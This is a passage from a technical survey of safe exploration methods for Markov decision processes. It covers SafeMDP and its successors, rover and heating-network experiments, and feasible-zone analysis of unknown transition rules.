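The number of measurements is a reasonable measure of total effort when learning a function, but it leaves out the moves an agent must make between measurements in a Markov decision process. Turchetta and colleagues note that there are typically far more moves than measurements. Their agent always goes to the most uncertain expander, however far away it is, which makes each measurement as informative as possible but can lead to long trips.

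Suppose a corridor has 100 states, with one expander at each end and intervals of almost equal width. The agent measures at the left end, which narrows that interval and leaves the right end as the most uncertain. It walks 99 steps and takes a reading there, after which the left end is the most uncertain again. Ten readings can take almost a thousand moves. A function learner would take the same ten readings without travelling.

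Murali and colleagues bound the number of moves for CoLSafe-MDP by multiplying the number of measurements by the length of the longest trip. Suppose N nearby measurements always suffice to estimate a state's safety to the required accuracy. Exploring a map with M states then takes at most M·N measurements. Each trip takes at most D moves, where D is the length of the shortest route between the two visitable states that are furthest apart, so exploration takes at most D·M·N moves.

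One of their tests used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where D is 38 if there are no obstacles. With their settings and a required accuracy of ±0.1, N is 97. The bounds are then 38,800 measurements and about 1.5 million moves. Actual runs should need far fewer of both, since each measurement also gives the agent information about neighbouring squares.

### The rover needs safe moves, not just safe squares

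Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of the simulated Martian terrain described at the start. Whether this rover can safely enter a square depends on how steeply it has to climb, so the same square can be safe to enter from one direction and unsafe from another.

Adding an extra state to every move handles this. To go from square A to square B, the rover first enters a state that stands for "moving from A to B", whose only exit is B. The extra state's safety value is the height of A minus the height of B. SafeMDP can then run unchanged.

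The threshold is −tan 25°, or about −0.47, so the rover may climb at most 47 centimetres in one metre. It could climb a 30° slope, or 58 centimetres in one metre, so the threshold leaves a margin for error.

Descents have no corresponding limit. A descent always has a positive safety value, so a drop of ten metres passes the safety test, just as a gentle slope does. Only the return condition keeps the rover from driving over a cliff, and it would allow the drop if a gradual path led back up from the bottom. Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier rover, by contrast, had a limit of 45° on descents.

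The rover also doesn't know at the start where the ledges on this map are, whereas the agent in the example with eight states knew that it could not climb back up. The rover's map shows a move between every pair of neighbouring squares, as if Mars were flat, so the rover has to work out from its height readings which moves are too steep.

Suppose the model predicts that B is 30 centimetres lower than A, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the interval extends 1.4 standard deviations each way. The lower end of the interval is 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 for the descent, well above the threshold, and −0.30 − 0.28 = −0.58 for the climb back, below the threshold. The rover has certified the descent but not the climb back, so it may not go down until it has better readings or has found another route up.

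The Gaussian process models the height of each square, which also gives a prediction and an uncertainty for the difference in height between neighbouring squares. The prior has a standard deviation of 10 metres for each height and a length scale of 14.5 metres. Under this prior, neighbouring squares have such similar heights that the difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 metres. That is still too much uncertainty to certify any move between neighbouring squares as safe in both directions without height readings.

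### What happens when one condition is missing

The rover started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the map had a hill that it could not climb, and another had the crater. Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP with four alternatives. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
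| No return condition | Soon got into a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Drove across the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move |
| No expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The rover without the return condition failed in the same way as the agent that steps off the ledge. It kept to the slope limit, and no single move damaged it, but it soon had no safe move left. A function learner with the same safety model would not have got stuck, because it could have taken its next reading anywhere in the certified set.

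The version without the safety threshold still checked for a way back, but every square passed because, on a map that treats Mars as flat, every square is reachable from every other. The return condition works only together with certification, because the rover learns which moves are too steep from the safety function. This version also picked the most uncertain move anywhere on the map and ignored expanders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold.

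Without expanders, the rover chose the most uncertain allowed move. This is Schreiter and colleagues' rule for safe active learning, with the return condition added. On this map, it enlarged the safe set much more slowly than choosing readings specifically to enlarge it.

SafeMDP left out some safe squares around the crater because it needed more data to certify them. Its 525 readings may also have required a lot of driving. On open ground, the longest trip across the map is 188 moves, so the readings could take up to 98,700 moves, or almost 99 kilometres. The real distance was probably much shorter, but the algorithm does nothing to limit it.

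The rover experiment used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem's, so it supports the theorem's reasoning more than its numbers. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which by their formula means 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A move that only just passes the safety test then has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. With the theorem's intervals, the rover would never have left its seed set.

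Like Moldovan and Abbeel's method, the fixed β is meant to provide safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. A limit of 8% per iteration does not cap the number of failures over 525 iterations. The rover had no failures, partly because of the 5° margin and perhaps partly because of luck.

The rover also certified moves directly from the latest intervals of the Gaussian process. It used L only to find expanders and did not intersect the intervals with earlier ones, so a move that the rover needed for its return could, in principle, have lost its certification after a low reading. Turchetta and colleagues also report that they had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration at this resolution, which a rover on unmapped ground could not do by trial and error.

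The 80% figure comes from one map and one starting area, so it is weak evidence of how SafeMDP would do elsewhere. The way the alternatives failed is better evidence because it is what we would expect from the definitions. An agent that ignores whether it can get back gets stuck, and one that ignores the safety threshold attempts an unsafe move.

### Faster estimates and unreliable moves

CoLSafe-MDP keeps the three conditions but replaces the Gaussian process, which becomes slow with many readings. Murali and colleagues estimate f at each state by a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ. The agent keeps running totals for every state, and a new reading changes only the totals nearby, so an update takes the same time regardless of the amount of data. On a Martian map of 40 by 40 squares, the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds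 for a Gaussian process method.

The disadvantage is that f may differ by up to Lλ between a state and the places where the agent took its readings, so the interval extends at least Lλ each way even after thousands of readings. The agent therefore needs more iterations to expand its safe set. In the Mars test it made no unsafe moves, while the Gaussian process method made one. But Murali and colleagues used the same L for the Martian terrain as for their randomly generated grid. To rely on the guarantee, a rover would need an L that is valid for the terrain it is on.

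SafeMDP also assumes that every move goes as intended, but a rover on sand may slip. Shinde and colleagues allow for this in their set of safe states. To check that the robot can return, they keep a certified state only if some action there might bring the robot closer to home and cannot take it out of the set. They repeat this test on the remaining states until it removes none. On the way out, a move is allowed only if the robot can return from every state it might reach.

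Even a small chance of slipping can prevent the robot from exploring. Suppose each move on the open line has a 10% chance of carrying the robot two states instead of one, but never past either end. At state 0, it has certified only state 1. A step to the right might take it to state 2, which it has not certified, so it can never leave state 0.

If states 0 and 1 are both seeds, the robot can certify states 2 and 3 from state 1 and then step right, because it can return from both. It can also reach state 4, but only by repeatedly stepping right from state 2 until it slips onto state 4. It can't step right from state 3, because it might slip onto state 5, which is unsafe.

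Shinde and colleagues also extend their method to continuous spaces, where tracking exact sets of states would take too much computation. There they drop the return condition and require only that the robot be safe at each moment and on the way to the next target. The robot should stay safe but may be unable to finish its task. That is acceptable for a robot that can stop anywhere, but an aircraft needs a known way out before it enters a narrowing canyon.

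## What the agent is told to maximise in each problem

SafeMDP maps every state it can safely visit, whether or not there is anything useful there. Most users want something else from an exploring agent, such as an accurate model, a good engine setting or a visit to an interesting patch of rock. Kim and colleagues give a general formula that covers such tasks in both problems:

maximise J(x)

subject to c(x) ≤ 0 for every feasibility constraint c

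and g(x) ≥ h for every safety function g, each with its own threshold h

(They write f for J, g for c and s for g.) Here x may be an input, a state or a whole policy. SafeOpt is the special case in which J and g are the same function. The problem differs from ordinary constrained optimisation because g is unknown, J is often unknown, and every x the learner tries has to be safe.

The task determines J:

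| Task | The learner chooses | J | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a function | the next input | uncertainty about f | g(x) ≥ h |
| Optimising a function | the next input | f(x) | g(x) ≥ h |
| Exploring an MDP | the next state to measure | size of the visitable set | g ≥ h in every state on the way, reachable, returnable |
| Reinforcement learning in an MDP | a policy | discounted total reward | g ≥ h in every state on the way, reachable, returnable |

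The learner usually has to maximise a proxy for what its user wants, such as predicted uncertainty in place of the true error. A proxy for total reward is harder to find because it must assign a value to whole paths, including those through states the agent has not yet certified as safe.

That difficulty comes from the limits on movement. If an agent could move directly between any two states, and could also stay where it was, its best policy would be to go to the safe state with the highest reward and stay there, so maximising total reward would amount to optimising a function.

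### Changing the criterion or the exploration

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divided the field into two approaches. One changes the optimisation criterion, which defines the best policy. For example, the agent may maximise its return in the worst case, accept a lower average return for less variation, or maximise its return subject to constraints. The other approach changes the exploration process. The agent may start from demonstrations, take advice from a teacher, or use a measure of risk to avoid doubtful actions.

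A safer criterion doesn't prevent accidents during learning, because an agent that maximises its worst-case return still has to find out what the worst case is, possibly by having an accident. Safer exploration protects the agent while it learns, but the policy it learns may still be dangerous if the criterion ignores risk.

SafeMDP belongs partly to both approaches because its threshold is a constraint and its seed set is outside knowledge that guides exploration from the first step. Kim and colleagues point out that SafeMDP and two of its successors also use safety constraints and ergodicity together, although the 2015 survey treated them as features of different approaches.

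### A limit on the total or at every step

The usual constrained MDP gives each unsafe step a cost and limits the expected total:

E[Σ γᵗ · cost at step t] ≤ d

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 and d is the permitted total. The methods based on SafeMDP instead require g ≥ h at every step.

Suppose a rover earns 10 points on a direct route, which crosses one unsafe square, and 6 points on a detour, which crosses none. Crossing the unsafe square has a cost of 1, the limit d on expected cost is 0.1 per trip, and trips are short enough to ignore the discount. The best policy under the expected-cost limit takes the direct route with probability 0.1 on each trip. It earns 6.4 points on average and has an expected cost of 0.1. The limit at every step rules out the direct route. If the unsafe square wrecks the rover, a rover following the expected-cost policy has about a 0.5% chance of surviving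 50 trips.

Discounting can weaken the limit further. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe state at step 300 adds 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, to the total. A policy certain to drive into a crater at that step would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.1.

The two limits agree only if d is zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that unsafe steps have zero probability. A positive d makes sense for harm that builds up gradually, such as wear on a robot's joints, but not for harm that ends the run.

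### Planning on an optimistic and a pessimistic map

The operators of NASA's Mars rovers face the problem with the stricter limit. As of 2018, a rover sent panoramic images to Earth at the end of each Martian day. The operators then picked out hazards and scientific targets and planned the next drive, typically less than 100 metres. Wachi, Sui and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this kind of decision, SafeExpOpt-MDP, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*.

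The agent knows where each move leads, but not how safe or rewarding each state is. It models safety and reward with separate Gaussian processes and uses SafeMDP's three conditions to decide which states it may enter. It has to use the same moves to learn which states are safe, learn their rewards and collect the rewards it already knows about.

The agent sorts the states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones. It then plans twice, once on an optimistic map where every uncertain state is safe and once on a pessimistic map where every uncertain state is unsafe. Each plan gives a value for every possible next state, V⁺ on the optimistic map and V⁻ on the pessimistic one. The agent moves to the safe state with the highest

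V⁻ + η(V⁺ − V⁻)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. Wachi and colleagues used 0.5.

Suppose a move west is worth 10 on both maps. A move east is worth 4 on the pessimistic map but 20 on the optimistic one, because a ridge not yet certified as safe may lead to a valley with high rewards. With η = 0.5, the move east scores 12, so the agent goes east. With η = 0.3, it scores 8.8, so the agent goes west. In both cases the agent must stay off the ridge until it has certified the ridge as safe, so optimism changes the agent's direction without making it less safe.

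As long as the ridge counts as uncertain, the rule ignores how likely it is to be safe. The rule also doesn't choose readings specifically to certify the ridge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) reports that the agent sometimes got stuck with a mediocre reward because it had not expanded its safe set enough. The 2018 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the computed score approaches the same mixture of the ideal optimistic and pessimistic values, which may not be the value of the best safe policy.

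Wachi and colleagues compared the algorithm with SafeMDP, with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, and with two agents that had advance knowledge. The table shows rewards on the random grids as a share of the best agent's reward, and rewards on the Mars maps in points.

| Agent | Random grids | First Mars map | Second Mars map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 | 29 | 45 |
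| SafeMDP | 0.701 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 1.000 | 63 | 458 |

The lead of 0.034 over Moldovan and Abbeel's method on the random grids is small, given that results varied by about 0.2 from grid to grid and there were only 100 grids. SafeMDP's low scores are expected, because it isn't designed to maximise reward.

On the second Mars map, a square 1.75 kilometres on each side, the rover earned a point for each step in a region of scientific interest. It would have earned only 11 more points if it had known the safety function, and another 380 if it had also known where the region was. The ground near the start was all safe and held no reward, so the rover wandered at random until it found the region. Most of its loss therefore came from searching for the reward rather than from caution.

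### Exploring safety first, and stopping early

Wachi and Sui apply StageOpt's two stages to MDPs. In the first stage, their algorithm, SNO-MDP, expands the visitable set as SafeMDP does, but also records rewards. In the second, it stops expanding the set and maximises reward inside it. It plans as if each state's reward were at the upper end of its interval, so the agent tends to visit states whose rewards it may have overestimated, and the rewards it observes there correct the estimates.

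The first stage can take a very long time because the agent has to learn about every expander, including those far from any reward. Wachi and Sui therefore added a test for stopping early. The agent plans on an imaginary map that includes every state that might still turn out to be visitable. On this map, states that are already visitable have the reward at the lower end of their interval and all others have the reward at the upper end, which exaggerates the benefit of leaving the visitable set. If the best policy on this map still never leaves the set, the agent stops exploring safety.

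For example, suppose the agent can stay in any state it likes. Its best visitable state gives between 6 and 8 points per step, and the only uncertain state, a plateau, gives between 3 and 5. The agent can stop exploring, because the plateau's highest possible reward is below the visitable state's lowest. If the plateau might give 9 points, the agent has to keep exploring, even if the plateau is very unlikely to be safe.

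A second version of the test takes this probability into account by planning as if a move to an uncertain state could lead to a dead end with no reward, with the same probability as the state being unsafe. A plateau with a 10% chance of being safe then counts for at most a tenth of its optimistic value. This version does not guarantee a near-optimal reward. Both versions are as safe as the full first stage, since the agent only enters visitable states.

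Wachi and Sui prove, for the algorithm without early stopping and for the first version of the test, that the agent's policy is near-optimal at all but a limited number of steps. "Optimal" means the best policy within the set that the agent could eventually certify. The limit for full exploration is similar to SafeMDP's bound but has an extra factor D, the diameter of the MDP, so it counts moves as well as measurements. They define D over the whole map, so one inescapable crater makes the bound useless, as with UCRL2, although the safety guarantee still holds.

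Wachi and Sui tested the methods on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards. The table shows the reward over the whole run as a share of what an agent with full knowledge would earn.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, second stopping test | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, first stopping test | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, no early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

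Without early stopping, SNO-MDP earned less than the 2018 algorithm, even though SNO-MDP, unlike the 2018 algorithm, has a guarantee of near-optimal reward. The guarantee does not cover the exploration steps, which count towards the score. The best result came from using the stopping test that has no guarantee.

None of the methods took an unsafe action, so the test can't show which of them is safer. The agents used fixed confidence intervals instead of those in the theorems, and one map with one kind of reward is a narrow basis for ranking the methods.

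### Checking only what another algorithm wants

GoOSE, the module from *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, has no objective of its own. It takes an existing algorithm that ignores safety, such as GP-UCB, and checks each of its suggestions:

1. The other algorithm suggests a decision from among those that might still turn out to be safe.
2. If GoOSE has already certified the decision, the other algorithm may carry it out.
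3. If not, GoOSE looks for uncertain decisions that would help it reach a verdict. It takes a reading at a certified point that could certify one of them.
4. It repeats the third step until it has either certified the suggestion or ruled it out. If it rules it out, the other algorithm has to suggest something else.

The module works for both problems because it represents the possible decisions as points on a graph, with an arrow from one point to another if the learner may choose the second right after the first. In Bayesian optimisation, every point has an arrow to every other point. In an MDP, the arrows correspond to the available moves, and GoOSE requires a safe route to the suggested state and back.

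If the other algorithm picks state 2 on the open line of eight states from the previous section, GoOSE needs readings only at states 0 and 1 to certify that state, while SafeMDP would continue until it had certified state 4. If the other algorithm picks state 7, GoOSE has to keep exploring until it can rule that state out, and may need as many readings as SafeMDP. GoOSE's worst-case bound on measurements is therefore similar to SafeMDP's.

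GoOSE also adds states to the visitable set faster. SafeMDP looks one step ahead in each round, while GoOSE repeats its tests until they add nothing new before taking another reading. In a long corridor where each state's lower bound certifies the next, GoOSE can add the whole corridor in one round.

For Bayesian optimisation, the paper compares SafeOpt and StageOpt with GoOSE, using GP-UCB to suggest inputs to GoOSE. The tests used 40 random functions of one input and 10 of two inputs, and the safety function was the same as the function to maximise. GoOSE found good inputs faster, especially with two inputs. The boundary of the safe set is much longer in two dimensions, and the other methods took many readings on parts of it that were irrelevant to finding the best input.

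In the MDP experiments, the agent had to find a safe path to a given state. On 800 random grids, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. A further test used 64 start-goal pairs on maps of 16 places on Mars and included SafeExpOpt-MDP, adapted to favour states near the goal. The table shows averages relative to SafeMDP.

| Share of SafeMDP's figure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
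| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE took the fewest measurements, but its exploration routes had about 18 times the cost of those of SafeExpOpt-MDP. On Mars, that may outweigh the saving in measurements, though it would matter little on a test bench. Unlike SafeExpOpt-MDP, GoOSE is guaranteed to eventually find a path if a certifiable one exists. It could also be changed to rank nearby targets higher, but the experiments did not test this.

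The confidence intervals had a fixed width and the algorithm did not use a Lipschitz constant, as in the Wachi experiments. The results therefore support the idea of checking only relevant decisions, but not the theorem.

### Paying the agent to visit the frontier

An agent can also receive a reward for exploring. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that trains entirely in a simulator and then works in the real world without updating its policy. They want it to do its job and also collect data at the frontier of what the simulator covers well, where readings are informative and the agent is still close to familiar conditions.

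The obvious method, rewarding the agent for being at the frontier, tends to make it go to one spot there and stay, a behaviour called parking. SafeOpt avoids this because each reading narrows the confidence interval and makes the same input less attractive. An agent whose policy and uncertainty estimate are both frozen has no such reason to move on.

Their solution is to reward movement. Let U(s) be the uncertainty in state s, ∇U the direction in which it rises fastest, and Δ the agent's step. The extra reward for the step is

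a·(∇U · Δ) + b·(W∇U · Δ)

The weight a is positive below the chosen level of uncertainty, negative above it and zero at the frontier, so the first term draws the agent to the frontier from either side. In two dimensions, W rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards steps along the frontier. The second term's weight, b, is 1 at the frontier and decreases on both sides.

For example, if ∇U at the frontier has length 1 and points east, W∇U points south. The agent then gets a reward of 0.1 for a step of 0.1 to the south, −0.1 for the same step to the north, and 0 for standing still. It therefore keeps circling the uncertain region.

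In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, the agent circled the region as intended. When it also had a goal to reach, it collected data first and went to the goal towards the end of the run. An agent rewarded only for its position stayed in one part of the frontier.

Roknilamouki and colleagues wrote the uncertainty function by hand, so the test shows what the reward does when the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is right. In more than two dimensions, the agent can travel along the frontier in many directions, and they warn that it might keep to a single loop. The method also has no safety constraint. The agent loses reward for going too far into the uncertain region but may still do so, and the rate of unsafe moves in the test was low but not zero.

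### Switching exploration off

In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026) use the gap between optimistic and pessimistic plans to decide when to stop exploring. They tested their controller on a simulated district heating network, in which a central station sends hot water to five consumers. The controller models the heating system with a neural network and treats only the neural network's last layer as uncertain. It plans two hours ahead and revises the plan as readings come in.

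Every plan must keep the water temperature and the station's power within their limits, even at the unfavourable end of their confidence intervals. It must also end in a set of states where the system can remain safely, which serves the same purpose as returnability.

The controller compares the cost of its best cautious plan with that of its best optimistic plan. If the difference is above a threshold, it explores to collect informative data while still trying to keep costs down. Otherwise, more knowledge could save little money, so the controller works only on its task. It resumes exploring if the difference grows again, for example because a new target takes the system into unfamiliar conditions. Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each exploration phase ends after a finite number of rounds and the limits always hold.

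In a simulation of one day, the controller explored until about 4 a.m. and never broke a limit. Heating cost €7,207.62, compared with €7,199.90 for a controller that knew the system exactly and €7,458.89 for the common practice of keeping the supply temperature constant. Learning therefore added less than €8 to the cost. But the controller started with exact values for all of the neural network except the last layer, and a real heating system would not match its model so well.

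### Are constraints just part of the objective?

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about whether a constraint differs in any important way from the objective. One side regards the constraint g ≥ h as another way for the designer to specify what the agent should achieve. On this view, constrained optimisation is mainly a method for stating goals, and it contributes to safe exploration only if it limits the risks the agent takes to learn.

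This view distinguishes exploring to raise reward in the current episode, or training run, from exploring that only helps in later episodes. An agent will look round a corner without any special incentive if doing so may raise its reward in the same episode. But it gains nothing in the current episode from the second kind of exploring, so the designer has to encourage it, for example by adding random actions. On this view, safe exploration means making these experiments less harmful to the reward.

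The other side starts from how engineers use the term. Engineers want to train a self-driving car without any collisions, and they use what they know about driving to guide the training. A collision is an accident because the engineer did not intend it, whatever the agent's objective is. Critics object that by this standard most failures that worry AI safety researchers are accidents. Defenders accept that the definition doesn't suit very powerful systems but consider it useful for current ones.

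The first side is right if the agent knows g. The designer can then replace the constraint with a penalty for unsafe states that is larger than any total reward the agent could earn, and the best policy stays the same whenever a safe one exists. But if the agent doesn't know g, the penalty can't keep it from entering an unsafe state before it learns that the state is unsafe. One agent might learn about a cliff by falling off it, and another by first certifying that the ground ahead is safe. Both can have the same objective, so the difference comes from how they explore.

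An episode is also different in the two problems. For a function learner, each trial is effectively an episode, and the learner explores entirely for the benefit of later trials. SafeMDP's agent has one continuous run. Some researchers expect the boundaries between episodes to disappear as AI systems learn continuously, which would also remove the distinction between exploring to benefit later episodes and exploring to benefit the current one.

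Another proposal is to judge an agent by its regret over its whole life, including training. If the penalty for an accident is large enough to dominate the total, an agent must be careful to keep its regret low. But safety then depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut has a 50% chance of being safe, in which case it saves a car 1 point on each of its next 10,000 trips. Otherwise, the car crashes once, loses 1,000 points and never uses the shortcut again. Trying the shortcut gains 4,500 points on average, so an agent that minimises expected regret would take the risk. To prevent this, the designer would have to set the penalty for a crash above 10,000 points, while a safety limit at every step forbids the attempt whatever the penalty.

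## When the transition rule is the unknown function

SafeMDP's agent knows where each action leads and has to learn which states are safe. A robot on unfamiliar ground may have the opposite problem. It may see that the edge of a platform is dangerous but not know how far its next step will carry it. The unknown function is then the transition rule F, which maps a state s and an action a to the next state F(s, a).

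To learn F safely, the agent has to avoid actions that might lead somewhere dangerous, but it needs to know F to tell which actions those are. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent also starts without knowing the transition rule, but it has a probability distribution over the possible rules and accepts some risk. An agent can also use a set of possible outcomes for each action and a limit on how fast F changes.

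### Moves with no bad outcome

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), let the agent make a move only if every state it might lead to is safe. Moves are deterministic, and F is Lipschitz continuous in both the state and the action, with known constants L_s and L_a. If the agent has seen action a′ in state s′ lead to s″, then for any other state s and action a

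d(F(s, a), s″) ≤ L_s·d(s, s′) + L_a·d(a, a′)

Each observed move therefore places F(s, a) inside a ball around s″. The possible outcomes of a move are the states in all these balls.

In this method, a state is safe if the agent knows how to return from it to an initial safe set. The method has no safety function, so returnability is the only requirement. At the start, the agent knows a route between any two states in the initial set. It then adds to the safe set every state that has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set, and repeats this until it finds no more.

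In one test, a robot jumps along a line. Within 3 units of the centre the ground is firm, and jumps go as far as intended. Further out, mud shortens the jumps, and from 9 units outwards the robot can't move at all. Suppose the robot has jumped 3 units towards the centre from position 3 and landed at position 0. Position 4 is one unit further out and L_s is 3, so the same jump from there must land within 3 units of 0, which is firm ground. Position 4 is therefore safe, even though the robot has no data yet on how deep the mud is there. Adding position 4 to the safe set lets in positions slightly further out. By repeating this check, the robot can extend the set to 4.5 on both sides, given the mirror-image observation from position −3. To extend it further, the robot has to jump from muddy ground and observe where it lands.

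The agent scores each possible experiment by how much it expects the experiment to narrow the possible outcomes of all moves, divided by the number of moves needed to carry it out. A long trip therefore lowers an experiment's score, unlike in SafeMDP. On the way to an experiment, the agent uses only moves whose outcomes it knows.

Random jumps soon left the robot stuck in the mud. The method of Bıyık and colleagues enlarged the safe set faster than choosing randomly among safe jumps, and it also did better than a rule that picked the move with the largest expected immediate growth in the safe set. In a second test, on hilly ground, that rule extended the safe set to 6.2 units on one side but only 1.7 on the other, then kept the robot near the far edge for the rest of the 2,000-action run. No method found the whole safe set within 600 actions.

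The guarantee is certain rather than probable, because it depends only on L_s and L_a. But both tests had a single state variable. The number of states on the edge of the safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the agent has to explore all of them.

### Feasible zones

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far exploration of this kind can go. Their agent knows which states break the safety limits, so only F is unknown. It starts with an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for every state and action that must include the true next state. The model has no probabilities, because a strict guarantee has to cover even unlikely outcomes.

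A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs with two properties:

1. Every state in the zone is within the safety limits.
2. Every possible next state of every pair in the zone is itself a state in the zone, with at least one action to take there.

An agent that stays in the zone therefore always has another permitted action. The zone consists of state-action pairs rather than states because one state may have both safe and unsafe actions. The union of two feasible zones is also feasible, so every uncertain model has a largest feasible zone.

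To find it, Yang and colleagues compute a number G(s, a) for every pair. If s breaks a limit, G is 1. Otherwise

G(s, a) = γ · max over possible next states s′ of [ min over actions a′ of G(s′, a′) ]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The maximum assumes the worst possible next state and the minimum assumes the agent's best response to it. If the worst case leads to a violation after k steps, G is γᵏ. If it never does, G is 0, and the pair belongs to the largest feasible zone.

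### Shrinking the model and enlarging the zone

The agent can explore everything inside the zone without danger, and what it learns there narrows the uncertain model. The narrower model then has a larger feasible zone. The algorithm, called safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between the two:

1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. The agent tries every pair in that zone, and the model keeps only the outcome it observed for each.
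3. For pairs outside the zone, the algorithm removes each outcome that no transition rule with Lipschitz constant L could produce, given the rest of the model.

The result of the second and third steps is the least uncertain model, the most that the agent can learn from that zone.

For example, suppose a winch pulls a trolley along positions 0 to 5 on a platform, and position 6 is over the edge. In truth, each pull moves the trolley one place inwards, towards 0, and at 0 it stays put. The agent knows this for positions 0 and 1. For the others, it knows the next position only to within two places of the true one. There is only one action, so the feasible zone is just a list of positions. With L = 2, exploration goes as follows:

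| Round | Possible next positions from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | from 5 | Feasible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 3 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

At the start, a pull from position 2 might move the trolley out to 3, and further pulls might take it to 4, 5 and over the edge. The agent knows that a pull from position 1 leads to 0. With L = 2, a pull from position 2 can therefore lead no further out than 2, so position 2 becomes feasible. The agent tries the pull, sees the trolley move to 1, and can certify position 3 in the same way.

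With L = 1, which is also a valid constant here, the agent could certify all six positions in the first round. With L = 3 it could never certify a new position. A pull from position 2 might lead to 3, because a winch that moved the trolley outwards from position 2 onwards would be consistent with everything the agent knows.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process must therefore stop at a point where neither changes, which they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The final zone can be smaller than the truly safe one. For L = 3, the agent is left with positions 0 and 1 although all six are safe. The model may still be uncertain outside the zone, and the agent has no safe experiment left that would reduce that uncertainty. The final zone corresponds to SafeOpt's certifiable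 set, which can also leave out safe inputs.

### Why the agent needs continuity

Yang and colleagues also prove that the largest feasible zone can grow only if the agent rules out some possible outcome of a pair outside it. But the agent can only collect data inside the zone, so those data must carry information about pairs outside it. They conclude that F needs some form of continuity. Without a limit such as L, the agent could learn nothing about a pull from position 2 by seeing the trolley move from 1 to 0.

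The proof shows only that the agent needs some link between the inside and the outside. Continuity is one such link, and a formula with unknown coefficients is another. For example, an engineer who knows the equations for a vehicle but not its mass can work out the mass at low speed and predict how the vehicle will behave at high speed. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes the transition rule with known features and unknown coefficients, and uses this structure to build and enlarge a safe set from data.

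### Why exact pruning is NP-hard

Removing every impossible outcome can take far too long. Yang and colleagues describe the problem as a graph with one dot for each candidate outcome of each pair. A line joins two dots for different pairs if their outcomes are compatible with L. A complete transition rule consists of one dot for every pair, with lines between all the chosen dots. A set of dots that are all joined to each other is called a clique. An outcome is therefore possible only if its dot belongs to a clique with one dot for every pair, and finding large cliques is NP-hard.

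The 3SAT problem from Moldovan and Abbeel's proof can also be written in this form. Each clause becomes a state-action pair, and each of its three terms is a possible next state. All the pairs are one unit apart, and L = 1. Two terms are one unit apart if both can be true, and two units apart if they contradict each other. A transition rule consistent with L then exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

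The practical version of the algorithm uses a simpler test, which removes an outcome only if some other pair has no outcome compatible with it. This never removes the true outcome if L is valid, but it can leave impossible ones in place. Suppose three pairs A, B and C lie one unit from each other and L is 1. The six corners of a hexagon with sides of one unit are possible next states for A, B, C, A, B and C in turn, and the true next states are far away. Each corner passes the test because its two neighbours are compatible outcomes for the other two pairs. But a transition rule that used any corner would need three corners all within one unit of each other, and no such three exist. Keeping impossible outcomes can make the final zone smaller, but not unsafe.

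Even the simpler test is slow. Its worst-case running time grows as N³M³ for N pairs with up to M possible next states each. The smallest useful state grid for a robot arm with several joints is already far too large for this test, and Yang and colleagues suggest using neural networks to approximate both the zone and the model.

### Staying safe and getting back

Control engineers call the second property of a feasible zone forward invariance. An agent inside a zone with this property can stay there, and so stay safe, forever, though it may not be able to return to where it started.

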